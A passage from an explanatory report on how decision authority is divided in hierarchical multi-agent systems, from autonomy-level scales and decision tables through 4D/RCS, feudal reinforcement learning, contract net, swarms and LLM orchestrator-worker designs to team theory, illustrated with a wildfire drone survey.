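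Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went further than Kaber and questioned whether levels predict human performance well enough to guide design. Mica Endsley considered levels useful but wanted a broader model. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she sets a separate level for each function, such as guidance or the assignment of tasks, and lets it change over time. This approach avoids much of the Defense Science Board's criticism because it doesn't assign one permanent level to a whole system.

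Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the levels as part of a model of trade-offs. The model's best-known prediction is the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works properly, but performance suffers more when it fails. Testing this requires comparing higher and lower degrees of automation, which requires some kind of scale. In a later study, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the effect applies in complex real workplaces, but Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested it.

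Buyers and regulators have a more practical reason to want levels, since they must compare products they did not build. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs a software agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows. They demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a framework for building applications from several language-model agents. Inspecting the code could be a useful first check because, unlike most assessments, it does not require running the agent. But a reviewer who found an approval step in the code would still need to know which agent it stopped and who gave the approval.

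*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) reports that the English and Scottish Law Commissions, which advise their governments on law reform, consider levels legally meaningless because a vehicle either is autonomous or is not. In their view, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system are responsible for harm if the vehicle is autonomous, and otherwise the driver is. This weakens the case for using levels in regulation, because a court needs one clear boundary, although a safety inspector might still use finer grades to decide how much testing a vehicle needs.

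### Each agent's share in a decision

One alternative to a single number for the whole hierarchy is to grade each agent on each goal. Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, use a thermostat to show why. A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range by itself, but it doesn't choose the range. People who disagree about whether it is autonomous are usually thinking of different goals.

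Barber and Martin define an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which it decides how to pursue that goal without other agents intervening. They distinguish intervening in the decision from changing the agent's surroundings or beliefs. If a falling tree blocks a drone's path, or another drone reports smoke ahead, the drone may change course without losing autonomy in this sense. It loses autonomy if its leader assigns it a new route.

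In Sanchis's summary of this work, an agent can have one of four shares in a decision:

1. It carries out another agent's orders.
2. It decides together with other agents.
3. It decides alone for itself.
4. It decides for itself and for others.

The team leader has the fourth share in decisions about routes, and its drones have the first. Each drone has the third share in decisions about obstacle avoidance. If two leaders must agree on the border between their sectors, both have the second share in that decision.

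These shares show why autonomy can't simply be added up across a hierarchy. A leader can decide the routes of four drones only if they follow its orders, so raising the leader's share lowers theirs. An average may not show this transfer of authority, because the leader's gain and the drones' losses can cancel out.

The distinction between orders and information is the weak point. A leader that tells a drone only about the northern path has in effect chosen that path without sending an order. Barber and Martin would classify each message by its main effect, but they admit this is difficult when nobody knows how the receiving agent works internally.

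### Levels based on what agents can achieve

In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz ask what an agent's algorithms can accomplish, regardless of who gives the orders. A robot R's behaviour potential, BP(R), is the set of all courses of events it could produce from any starting point within a time limit. Its success potential, SP(R), is the subset that reaches the goal. The ratio of their sizes, |SP(R)| / |BP(R)|, is the robot's fulfilment, which indicates how rarely it needs help. A thermostat can have a fulfilment of 1 because it always succeeds at its single, simple task.

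A robot's level depends on which successes it achieves rather than on the ratio. Robot R<sub>1</sub> has a higher level than R<sub>2</sub> only if SP(R<sub>1</sub>) contains everything in SP(R<sub>2</sub>) and more, so many pairs of robots cannot be ranked. Goodrich and colleagues illustrate this with three control programs for a simulated robot that must cross a walled grid, where 60% of its moves go in the wrong direction. Over 50 trials, the first program succeeded every time the second did and in other trials too, so it has the higher level. The third reached the goal only twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where the first had failed. The first program therefore does not rank above the third, even though it was far more successful overall. Because the robot's movement is so random, one lucky run can prevent a ranking, which makes the definition rather strict for practical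 use.

For the two survey designs, however, it gives a sensible answer. Suppose a complete map needs two plans, one after the other. If the link to the drones fails after they receive the second plan, only the free-drone design completes the map. If the operator loses contact before approving the second plan, only the free-planner design does. Each design succeeds in a case where the other fails, so neither has the higher level.

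The definitions also apply to groups. Synergy is what a combined group can do that its parts cannot do separately, such as two robots pushing a box too heavy for either. Interference is what a group can no longer do once new members join. Goodrich and colleagues ran 1,800 simulated searches with swarms of 50, 100 and 200 agents, each sharing information with its seven nearest neighbours. In open ground, about 45% of the agents in the smallest swarm reached the goal, and larger swarms did better. With obstacles, larger swarms did worse. At the higher of two obstacle densities, about 20% of the agents reached the goal in swarms of 50, but only a few per cent did in swarms of 200.

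Goodrich and colleagues attribute the decline to interference, because obstacles split the swarm into parts that couldn't pass on the goal's location. But they set the number of obstacles in proportion to the number of agents, so a swarm of 200 faced 40 obstacles while a swarm of 50 faced 10. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the obstacles alone.

Helping one agent can also weaken another. An operator who checks every plan may improve the planner's results but have no time left to talk to the fire crews. Goodrich and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a robot can't manage everything alone. The robot does best if it asks a person before acting, but the person and robot together do best if the robot acts first and reports afterwards. The case shows that the best level of autonomy for one agent may not be the best for the group.

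### A table of decisions and layers

Success potential measures what the survey can achieve, but a designer must still write down who decides what. The simplest way is a table with one row for each decision and one column for each layer. Here is one possible design for the survey:

| Decision | Operator | Planner | Team leader | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which area to survey | decides | proposes | is informed | not told |
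| How to divide the area among teams | may veto | decides | proposes | not told |
| Which route a drone flies | not told | is informed | decides | proposes |
| How to avoid an obstacle | not told | not told | is informed | decides |
| When to return on low battery | is informed | is informed | proposes | decides |
| Whether to abandon the mission | decides | proposes | is informed | is informed |

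The table keeps the useful part of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the distinction between needing approval, facing a veto and merely reporting. It also shows which two parties each entry concerns, and it can treat a team leader the same way as a person.

The table makes some mistakes easy to find. A row in which nobody decides is a gap, and a row with two deciders needs a rule for disagreements. The table also helps predict the effects of a broken link. Losing a party that decides can stop the work, while losing one that may only veto removes a safeguard but lets the work continue. If the drones lose contact with the command post, they can still avoid obstacles and return on low battery, because they decide in those two rows. To handle the other four decisions in the meantime, they need a separate rule for moving authority during the flight.

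Each entry also needs limits. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* uses the term "authorised power" for the range of actions that one part of a hierarchy may take without referring to its superior, with all other actions forbidden. For example, a drone might be allowed to swerve up to fifty metres to avoid obstacles, and the operator's veto might expire after thirty seconds. An agent whose entry is "decides" may still decide badly.

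The table is least reliable where one decision affects another. The operator decides which area to survey, but if she sees only the planner's proposals, the planner has already limited her choice. Limiting each agent's authority doesn't solve this problem. The nine drones that turned for home in the headwind each stayed within their authority, but together they determined the decision in the last row of the table, which lists drones only as informed.

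## How do layered architectures divide decisions among their parts?

A designer can fill in a table of decisions and layers by hand for one wildfire survey, but this takes too long for a system with hundreds of parts or one whose tasks change every hour. Engineers therefore use architectures, which divide decisions by applying the same rules to every part. The six designs below range from a strict chain of command to a marketplace. They differ in who sets the goals, who chooses the means, what a subordinate may refuse and what information travels back up.

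### A command tree for military vehicles

The most literal hierarchy of the six follows an army's organisation chart. Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002), in *4D/RCS*, describe a NIST architecture that covers everything from a single motor to a battalion of 160 or more vehicles. Its basic unit is a node, which takes orders from a superior and gives orders to subordinates. A node can be a program or a human commander with a staff. Each one has four functions:

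- **Sensory processing** turns sensor signals into recognised objects and events, partly by comparing them with what the node expected to observe.
- **World modelling** maintains the node's maps and other knowledge, and predicts what would happen if the node tried a given plan.
- **Value judgment** weighs the predicted costs, risks and benefits.
- **Behaviour generation** makes the plans and carries them out.

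A node's superior sets its goal but takes no part in choosing the plan. Within the node, behaviour generation proposes a plan, the world model predicts its result, and value judgment scores the prediction. The node repeats this process until its planning time runs out, keeping the plan with the best score. That plan contains a series of steps for each subordinate.

Nodes at different levels plan over very different periods:

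| Level | What the node coordinates | Plans ahead | Makes a new plan about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 hours | 25 minutes |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Section | A few vehicles | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Vehicle | One vehicle's subsystems | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Subsystem | For example, everything involved in driving | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
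| Primitive | Groups of motors that affect one another | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Servo | Individual motors | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds |

Albus and colleagues call such numbers illustrative, and a second table in their report gives slightly different ones. In that table, for instance, the vehicle node plans 50 seconds ahead and the company node replans every 30 minutes. The table also lists suggested times for each node to react to a surprise without waiting for a new plan, from 0.005 seconds at the servo level to 20 seconds at the battalion level.

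They also give a formula for the number of levels, N = log<sub>k</sub>(P<sub>H</sub> / P<sub>L</sub>), where P<sub>H</sub> and P<sub>L</sub> are the longest and shortest planning periods and k is the typical number of steps in a plan. With k = 10, P<sub>H</sub> = 24 hours and P<sub>L</sub> = 0.05 seconds, the formula gives about 6.2, but the table has eight levels. Part of the difference is that the formula counts the gaps between levels, and eight levels have seven gaps. The rest is because the planning periods near the top differ by a factor of about five rather than ten.

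The layers exist so that no node has to handle both a wide area and fine detail. Albus and colleagues suggest maps of about 64,000 cells each for the lower levels. The driving subsystem's map reaches 50 metres with cells of 40 centimetres, while the section's reaches 2 kilometres with cells of about 30 metres. A boulder doesn't show up on the section's map, so the section node could not steer around it even if it had the authority to do so. The driving subsystem's map shows the boulder but not the distant hill that the section has to reach. Each node therefore makes the decisions that its map's range and resolution allow.

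The map sizes don't quite fit the planning periods, though. Albus and colleagues give the sizes for vehicles moving at about 10 metres per second, and at that speed a vehicle would leave the section's map just over three minutes into a ten-minute plan.

### One order down and one report up

Suppose a section node has to send a vehicle to a point ten minutes away, on an open road at 10 metres per second. The order passes through five levels:

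1. The section node plans waypoints about one minute apart and orders the vehicle to the nearest one, 600 metres ahead.
2. The vehicle node plans points five seconds apart and gives the driving subsystem a goal 50 metres ahead.
3. The driving subsystem plans a path around any obstacles, with points half a second, or 5 metres, apart.
4. The primitive node works out speeds and turns that the vehicle can make without rolling over, in steps of half a metre.
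5. The servo node sends new signals to the motors every 0.005 seconds, or every 5 centimetres of road.

Each order contains an action, a goal and a deadline, and the same three items for the next step. A subordinate therefore sees two steps of its superior's plan but does not learn what the whole plan is for. Albus and colleagues argue that in a well-designed system a planner seldom needs to know more. If a subordinate needs more time to prepare, the superior should send it a separate order to get ready.

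Suppose a fallen tree blocks the road. The driving subsystem first tries to correct small departures from its plan by steering. If the error passes a set limit, the subsystem takes a prepared emergency action, such as stopping, and makes a new plan. It also sends the vehicle node status messages with its estimated time of arrival and its predicted position, speed and heading at the deadline, so the vehicle node can detect a delay before the vehicle is late. If the subsystem finds no way past the tree, the vehicle node looks for a detour on its larger map. If that fails too, the section node changes the plan. A node at any level may also ask a human operator for help.

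This rule spares the higher nodes from handling every minor problem, but it would not by itself have stopped the nine drones in the headwind from ending the survey. Their status messages would have contained enough information to predict the end of the mission, but the planner would have detected this in time only if it compared messages from different drones.

A node may refuse an order that it cannot carry out, but not one that it merely judges to be unwise. If it has no procedure for the task, lacks the resources or finds that a required condition doesn't hold, it replies that it can't do the task and says why. For example, a drone ordered to photograph a strip that had already burned out would still have to do so, unless the designer had made live fire a condition of the task.

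In a 4D/RCS system, the amount of choice left to subordinates can vary without any change to the organisation chart. Each node has a job assignor, which divides up the task, and a scheduler for each subordinate. The designer can let the job assignor do most of the scheduling, which amounts to micromanagement, or let the schedulers negotiate over jobs and resources among themselves, which works more like a market.

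Only orders and status reports have to follow the tree. Any two nodes may exchange other information, and a vehicle may help a neighbour on request, without orders from above. Because radio links are unreliable, each vehicle also carries software copies of its section, platoon and company nodes to estimate what the real ones would order. In the survey, a drone that lost contact with its team leader could use a copy of the leader's software to choose its next strip. But two drones running the same software with different information might choose the same strip.

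### Managers that control the rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good results. In a system with many layers, it is hard to tell which part earned the reward. Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, propose a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for its sub-managers and controls their rewards. A sub-manager doesn't need to understand its orders at first. It learns what an order means by finding out which actions bring a reward when that order is in force.

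Dayan and Hinton's principle of reward hiding is that a manager rewards a sub-manager for reaching the subgoal it set, whether or not this helps the manager reach its own goal:

| Sub-manager reaches its subgoal? | Manager reaches its own goal? | Sub-manager gets a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

The sub-manager's reward depends only on the left-hand column. A sub-manager that helps its manager by accident therefore goes unrewarded, which may seem unfair, but this rule makes learning much easier. Untrained managers set many useless subgoals, and if sub-managers lost rewards for their managers' mistakes, they might never learn to carry out orders. With reward hiding, the lower levels can become competent before the top level first succeeds.

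Information hiding limits what each level knows. A sub-manager doesn't know what task its manager received, and the manager's superior doesn't know how the manager divided up the work. A manager needs to know only whether a sub-manager has finished its task and how much effort it used.

Dayan and Hinton demonstrated the idea with a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, and gave each region a manager. A mid-level manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search within the current one. It learned from a move only if the levels below had carried out their orders. The feudal system learned more slowly than an ordinary learner at first but faster later.

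Because of how the regions divided the maze, the system also learned to go north at one square where south was better. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a sub-manager could sometimes take a shortcut if it knew the goal of its manager's superior. But if every sub-manager had this knowledge, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and the hierarchy would lose its purpose. They are more concerned that a high-level manager may see too little detail to predict the results of its orders, which can make the problem impossible to solve.

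All the managers in the maze were parts of one agent, and only one was active at each level. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) extended the method to separate agents acting at the same time. In one of its simulations, a worker must travel to the correct landmark out of twelve but doesn't know which it is. The manager knows but cannot move or see where the worker is. It can only send messages, each assigning the worker a landmark.

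If x is the worker's position, g the landmark the manager assigned and g* the correct landmark, the rewards are proportional to:

- worker's reward: −d(x, g)
- manager's reward: −d(x, g*)

Here d is distance, so the maximum for both rewards is 0. Suppose the manager assigns a landmark 8 units from the right one, and the worker goes there. The worker gets a reward of 0, while the manager gets −8. The manager therefore has a strong reason to choose a different landmark next time, while the worker has none to change its behaviour.

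Ahilan and Dayan found it important for the manager not to change the worker's goal too often. They made it repeat each message for 8 of the 25 time steps in an episode, because a worker can't learn to reach a goal that changes at every step. They also trained the worker first, while the untrained manager was still choosing landmarks more or less at random, so that the worker got practice with all of them.

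In another simulation, three workers had to cover three targets without colliding. Ahilan and Dayan penalized the workers for collisions but not the manager, so reward hiding was incomplete. A worker can therefore resist the manager to a limited extent, since it may do better to stay away from its target if another worker is in the way. The manager can also send workers along dangerous routes without any penalty for the collisions.

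A feudal worker has no way to tell its manager that it refuses a task, and it may have no way to report back at all. In the landmark simulation, the manager learned from its reward during training but never received information about the worker's position. A wildfire planner built this way could keep sending instructions to a drone that had crashed.

### Bidding for tasks

In both of these designs, a superior already knows who its subordinates are. Reid Smith proposed in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) that agents could find suitable partners separately for each task, by a method that resembles competitive tendering:

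1. **Announcement.** An agent with a task to hand out becomes its manager. It broadcasts a short description of the task, who is eligible, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes.
2. **Bid.** Eligible agents with time to spare compare the announcements they have received and bid for the tasks that suit them best.
3. **Award.** The manager compares the bids and sends the full task to the winner, which becomes the contractor.
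4. **Report.** The contractor chooses how to do the work and sends the manager its results, sometimes with progress reports along the way.

For example, a team leader in the survey might ask for bids on a smoky strip of forest from drones with a heat camera and at least 40% battery. Two drones reply with their distances and battery levels, and the leader picks the closer one. The team's other two drones don't bid because one lacks the camera and the other is busy, so the leader doesn't need to keep a record of which drones are free.

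"Manager" and "contractor" are temporary roles in this design. A contractor can divide its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of other agents. A hierarchy several layers deep can form this way and disappear when the work is finished. An agent may even manage another agent on one task while working as its contractor on a different one.

In Smith's protocol, agents choose which tasks to bid on, and the manager chooses among the bidders. A manager can also offer a task directly to an agent it knows to be suitable, and that agent can accept or refuse. Unlike a node in 4D/RCS, an agent may decline a task it could perform because it expects to be more useful elsewhere.

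Bidding uses local knowledge well, but it can produce poor results when a manager awards tasks one at a time. Suppose drone A could reach the northern strip in one minute and the southern strip in two, while drone B would need two minutes and ten. If the manager announces the northern strip first, A wins it and B has to take the southern one, for a total flying time of eleven minutes. A central planner that compared both tasks at once would send A south and B north, for a total of four.

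Bidding also takes time. With four eligible drones, a single task can require seven messages (an announcement, four bids, an award and a report), while assigning it by direct order requires two (the order and a report). The delay hardly matters for a strip that takes ten minutes to photograph, but it makes bidding too slow for decisions such as how to avoid a tree.

### Hierarchies that form themselves

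Arthur Koestler coined "holon" in 1967 for something that is both a whole in itself and part of a larger whole. Albus and colleagues compare their nodes to holons because each node controls those below it while serving the one above. Engineers who design holonic factories emphasize the parts' independence more. In these factories, each machine and each customer order has its own software agent, and the agents form groups for a job and regroup when the work changes.

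PROSA, a factory architecture that Van Brussel and colleagues published in 1998, can include a central scheduler, but the scheduler only gives advice. The agents that represent the orders and machines make the decisions. They can follow the schedule on a normal day and ignore it when a machine breaks down, so the factory benefits from a global plan without having to stop whenever the plan is out of date.

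Robots can also build a chain of command while they work. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, wanted to combine the strengths of central control and flat groups. Flat groups are hard to design because engineers program individual robots but need a particular behaviour from the whole swarm. A central controller is easier to design, but it can become a bottleneck, and the whole group fails if the controller fails.

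Each robot in this design starts as the "brain" of a group of one. It carries a description of the structure the group should form and may also carry the mission's goals. When it meets another group, it can accept recruitment by giving up its role as a brain and temporarily letting a robot in that group supervise it. Groups of any size can merge this way. A brain can also reorganise its group or split it into several, each with its own brain.

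The brain sets goals for the whole group but communicates directly only with the robots immediately below it. Every robot sends sensor information to its supervisor and receives instructions from it. Setting up a new connection involves only two robots, so it gets no harder as the group grows. But information travels further in a large group. If each robot supervised four others, sensor information from the bottom of a 250-robot group would cross four connections to reach the brain.

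A robot's position in the hierarchy doesn't completely determine how much it decides. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that encounters a small obstacle while following instructions to move in a certain direction. It can temporarily negotiate more control over its own movement, go around the obstacle and then resume following its instructions. If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues with the same structure and mission goals.

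Zhu and colleagues tested the design with small wheeled robots and quadrotor drones. The robots had no satellite positioning or remote control station, and two robots could communicate only when one was in the other's field of view. In simulation, the design worked with up to 250 robots.

The robots decided for themselves only which of them filled each position. The designers set the structure and goals, and also determined when a robot would accept a supervisor, since all the robots in each experiment ran the same program. Letting the robots fill the positions themselves is valuable in a wildfire survey, where any drone might be lost. It would be harder to justify if the team leaders needed more powerful computers than the other drones could carry.

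### Orchestrators and workers

Systems built on language models often have just two layers, an orchestrator and the workers that carry out the parts of its task. The Research feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant is a well-documented example. Anthropic described it in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

1. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans how to answer it and saves the plan in a separate memory.
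2. It creates several workers and writes each one a task, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
3. The workers search at the same time. Each chooses its own search terms, judges the results and decides what to look up next.
4. The workers return their findings to the lead agent, which combines them and may create more workers to fill the gaps.
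5. When the lead agent has enough material, another agent adds the citations.

The work is divided because a language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Each worker can fill its own window with web pages and return only a short summary of the useful ones. The lead agent can therefore cover a wide subject without reading every page, much as a section node in 4D/RCS plans a long route without a map of every boulder.

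Workers depend heavily on how the lead agent words their tasks, because they don't automatically know the whole plan. In an early version, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This was, in effect, information hiding. Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers could learn what an unclear order meant over many attempts, but a worker here usually has one attempt at a new task, so Anthropic made the instructions more detailed.

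The lead agent also decides how many workers to create, so it sets its own span of control. Early versions sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. Anthropic then added guidelines to the lead agent's instructions, suggesting one agent for finding a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. These guidelines are written in ordinary language, so the lead agent can still create more workers than they suggest.

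In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for every worker in a set to finish before it continued. It couldn't redirect a worker halfway through, the workers couldn't coordinate with one another, and one slow worker could delay the entire system. A vehicle node in 4D/RCS, by contrast, receives predictions from its subsystems while they are still working.

A worker has no bidding stage in which to decline a task and no standard message for refusing one. But it replies in ordinary language, so it can explain that the sources don't exist, that the question is based on a mistake, or that it won't carry out a harmful request. It can therefore raise more kinds of objection than a 4D/RCS node can. However, the lead agent has to notice the objection and interpret it correctly, and a well-written answer can omit a gap that a fixed form would have required the worker to report.

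Summaries can also lose details as they pass from one agent to another. Anthropic addressed this by letting workers save some results in files and send the lead agent references to those files. A later agent can then use the original results instead of the lead agent's summary.

### The four answers compared

A designer can use different architectures in different parts of a system. In the survey, the planner could assign sectors by command, the team leaders could invite bids for individual strips, and the drones could form a new hierarchy if they lost a leader. The table below compares the designs in their basic forms.

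| Design | Who sets goals? | Who chooses the means? | What may a subordinate refuse? | What travels back up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4D/RCS | The node above, one or two steps at a time | Each node, within the limits of its order | Orders it cannot carry out | Status, predictions, sensor information and problems it could not solve |
| Feudal learning | The manager, by choosing what earns a reward | The worker, through learning | Nothing formally, although other costs may outweigh the reward | At most, whether the task is complete and what it cost |
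| Contract net | The agent that announces the task | The contractor, which may subcontract | Any task, by not bidding or by declining a direct offer | Bids, progress reports and results |
| Holonic factory (PROSA) | The agents for customer orders | The agents for orders and machines, with advice from a scheduler | The scheduler's advice | Information about the state of machines and orders |
| Self-organising swarm | The brain, within the mission the designers set | Each robot, with a share of control that can change during the task | Recruitment and, temporarily, instructions that conflict with local conditions | Sensor information, one connection at a time |
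| Orchestrator and workers | The user, then the lead agent for each part | The worker | No formal right, but it can object in its reply | Written findings or references to files |

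## When should a decision be made higher up, and when lower down?

In any architecture, each decision has to be assigned to a layer. A drone in thick smoke detects it first, and the information then reaches its team leader and later the planner. But the planner may have information that the drone lacks, such as that a neighbouring team has just climbed. Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*, describe this as a lack of knowledge at every level. Lower levels have detailed information about a small part of the system, while higher levels cover more of it but have to discard detail to keep the amount of information manageable. A decision made higher up can therefore take more of the system into account, but it is based on less detail and takes longer.

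### The theory of teams

Economists began to study this trade-off mathematically in the 1950s, with work such as Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955). Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. In *Economic Theory of Teams*, Marschak and Radner ask how best to provide information and allocate it among the members. The wildfire survey is a team in this sense if the fire service has given all its machines the same goal. The only questions left are then what each machine should know and which decisions it should make, because none has to be made to obey.

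People are not very good at answering these questions by intuition. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports a test in which sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation. Few made any calculations, and only 10% recommended the best design.

### Two teams and one map

The following example is an illustration derived here, not a published result. Two neighbouring teams photograph the fire, and each must choose a height to fly at. Let a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> be the chosen heights, measured up or down from a standard height. The smoke over each team determines the height that would suit it best, t<sub>1</sub> or t<sub>2</sub>. These local conditions are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Photographs taken from different heights are also harder to join into one map, so the teams share this loss:

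(a<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (a<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + c(a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The number c is the importance of matching heights. If c is 0, the teams can ignore each other.

First suppose each team leader decides alone and knows only about the smoke around its own team. It expects the other team to be at the standard height on average, so it should move only part of the way to its own best height and choose a<sub>1</sub> = t<sub>1</sub>/(1 + c). The expected loss is 2c/(1 + c), which is 1.0 when c = 1.

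Now let the planner choose both heights from the leaders' reports. The reports are late and leave things out, so they explain only a share r of the variance in each team's conditions. The planner's expected loss has two parts:

2(1 − r) + 2rc/(1 + 2c)

The first part of the planner's loss comes from what the reports miss, and the second from the compromise between two teams that need different heights. With c = 1, the loss is 0.8 if r = 0.9 and 1.2 if r = 0.6. The planner does better than the separate leaders whenever r exceeds 1 − (c/(1 + c))<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.75 for c = 1. If matching heights is ten times as important (c = 10), the planner does better once the reports explain more than about 17% of the variance.

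Delay alone can determine which layer should make a decision. Suppose the best height for a team has a correlation of 0.95 with its value a minute earlier, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further minute. An otherwise perfect report then explains 90% of the variance after one minute, 81% after two and 74% after three. At c = 1, the planner should choose the heights if its reports are two minutes old, but not if they are three. The best layer for a decision may therefore change during a flight if a radio link slows down or the wind picks up.

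### Nearly separate parts

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* describes when the parts of a system can be left largely to themselves. It calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

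Simon's example is a building with well-insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the cubicles within each room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to match one another. Anyone predicting the slow exchange of heat between rooms needs only each room's average temperature.

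A nearly decomposable survey would have a small c. When c = 1, a planner with perfect information could reduce the loss from 1.0 to 0.67. When c = 0.1, the same planner could reduce the loss only from 0.182 to 0.167, and a planner relying on reports would gain nothing unless they explained more than 99% of the variance. A designer can sometimes make c smaller, for instance by drawing the border between two teams along a river, where their photographs hardly need to match. The planner can then work with averages sent occasionally, as the upper nodes in 4D/RCS plan slowly on coarse maps.

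However, drones' decisions can be linked even when the drones interact only weakly. The nine drones in the headwind barely affected one another's flights, but they faced the same wind, and losing them all at once was unacceptable for the survey. A designer therefore has to check for shared causes and for results that depend on a total across agents, as well as for direct interactions.

### Why not send everyone the reports?

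The comparison between the planner and the leaders was slightly unfair, because only the planner received both reports. Suppose the planner forwards the reports to the leaders, who share its goal and still see their own smoke. The leaders could ignore the reports and do as well as before. They could also calculate the heights the planner would have chosen and fly at those. If they use the best rule available, they will therefore do at least as well as under either of the earlier arrangements.

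In this example they do better than both. Each leader starts from the planner's compromise, then adjusts for whatever the report missed about its own smoke, moving a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the difference. The expected loss is 2rc/(1 + 2c) + 2(1 − r)c/(1 + c). For c = 1, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Who chooses the heights | Loss if r = 0.9 | Loss if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, each knowing only its own smoke | 1.0 | 1.0 |
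| Planner, using the reports | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Leaders who also receive the reports | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The argument does not depend on these numbers. Agents that share a goal, have all the centre's information and can follow any rule the centre could follow will do at least as well as the centre, provided they agree on the rule in advance. If two plans are equally good and the leaders pick different ones, the result may be worse than either plan, but a simple tie-breaking convention would prevent this.

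A higher layer could pass on what it sees, so seeing more is not a sufficient reason to let it decide. The case for central authority must rest on some obstacle to sharing that information, or on a reason unrelated to information.

Limited communication is the most obvious obstacle to making decisions higher up. A radio channel may have room for one short order but not for pictures from every team. A decision may also be due before the parties have finished exchanging messages. Earlier economic models usually let the exchange continue until everyone had enough information for the best decision. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) uses team theory to study how efficiently messages about prices and demand convey information when the decision is due sooner.

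Unreliable communication can also lead the two leaders to choose heights that don't fit together, even if both correctly follow the agreed rule, because one may have the latest reports and the other an older set. A single order from a planner to both teams makes this mismatch less likely, but one team may miss the order, and neither receives one if the planner fails.

The remaining reasons for central authority are limited computing power, conflicting goals and accountability.

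### How hard is it to plan for separate agents?

The best rule is rarely as simple as the fraction in the height example. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits Radner with showing that linear rules are enough when costs are quadratic and all the random quantities follow normal distributions. Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard even for teams that decide only once, so there is probably no efficient method that solves every case exactly.

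Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams that act repeatedly. A system changes from step to step, partly at random and partly because of what the agents do. The question is whether any set of rules for the agents can earn at least a given total reward within a limited number of steps. The difficulty depends on who controls the system and what they see:

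| Control | Complexity class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One controller that sees the whole state | P-complete | A computer can solve it in time that grows moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size |
| One controller that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete | No polynomial-time method exists, and exact methods probably take even longer than exponential time |

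The last row holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state, because no agent has all of them at once. A single controller can work out the likely state from everything observed so far and then choose the best action. When two agents act separately, each must also consider what the other may have seen and how the other's rule would respond to it, so the two rules have to be chosen together.

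The proof relies on a puzzle about tiling a square board. In the simpler version, from an earlier paper of the same title by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, two agents each learn the position of one randomly chosen square and name a tile to put there. Neither learns the other's square. They lose a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a tile for every square so that all neighbouring tiles fit. A board whose width can be written in about twenty binary digits has around a trillion squares. A single controller that saw both positions would only have to find two tiles that fit each other.

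The problem already assumes one central planner that writes the rules for all the agents in advance, so this result doesn't prove that someone should be in command. The problem is hard because the agents act on separate information, and better communication can make it easier. Bernstein and colleagues mention an efficient algorithm for agents that share what they know about the state at every step. If the agents share it only every K steps, the number of cases that another algorithm must handle grows doubly exponentially with K.

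The result does support central command in a more limited way. If the planner chooses every action from the reports it receives and the leaders obey, the problem becomes one of a single controller with a partial view, which is much easier to solve. The solution ignores anything the leaders see but don't report, though a designer may reasonably accept that loss. However, the result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and many real teams can manage with rules that are good but not optimal.

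### Formal and real authority

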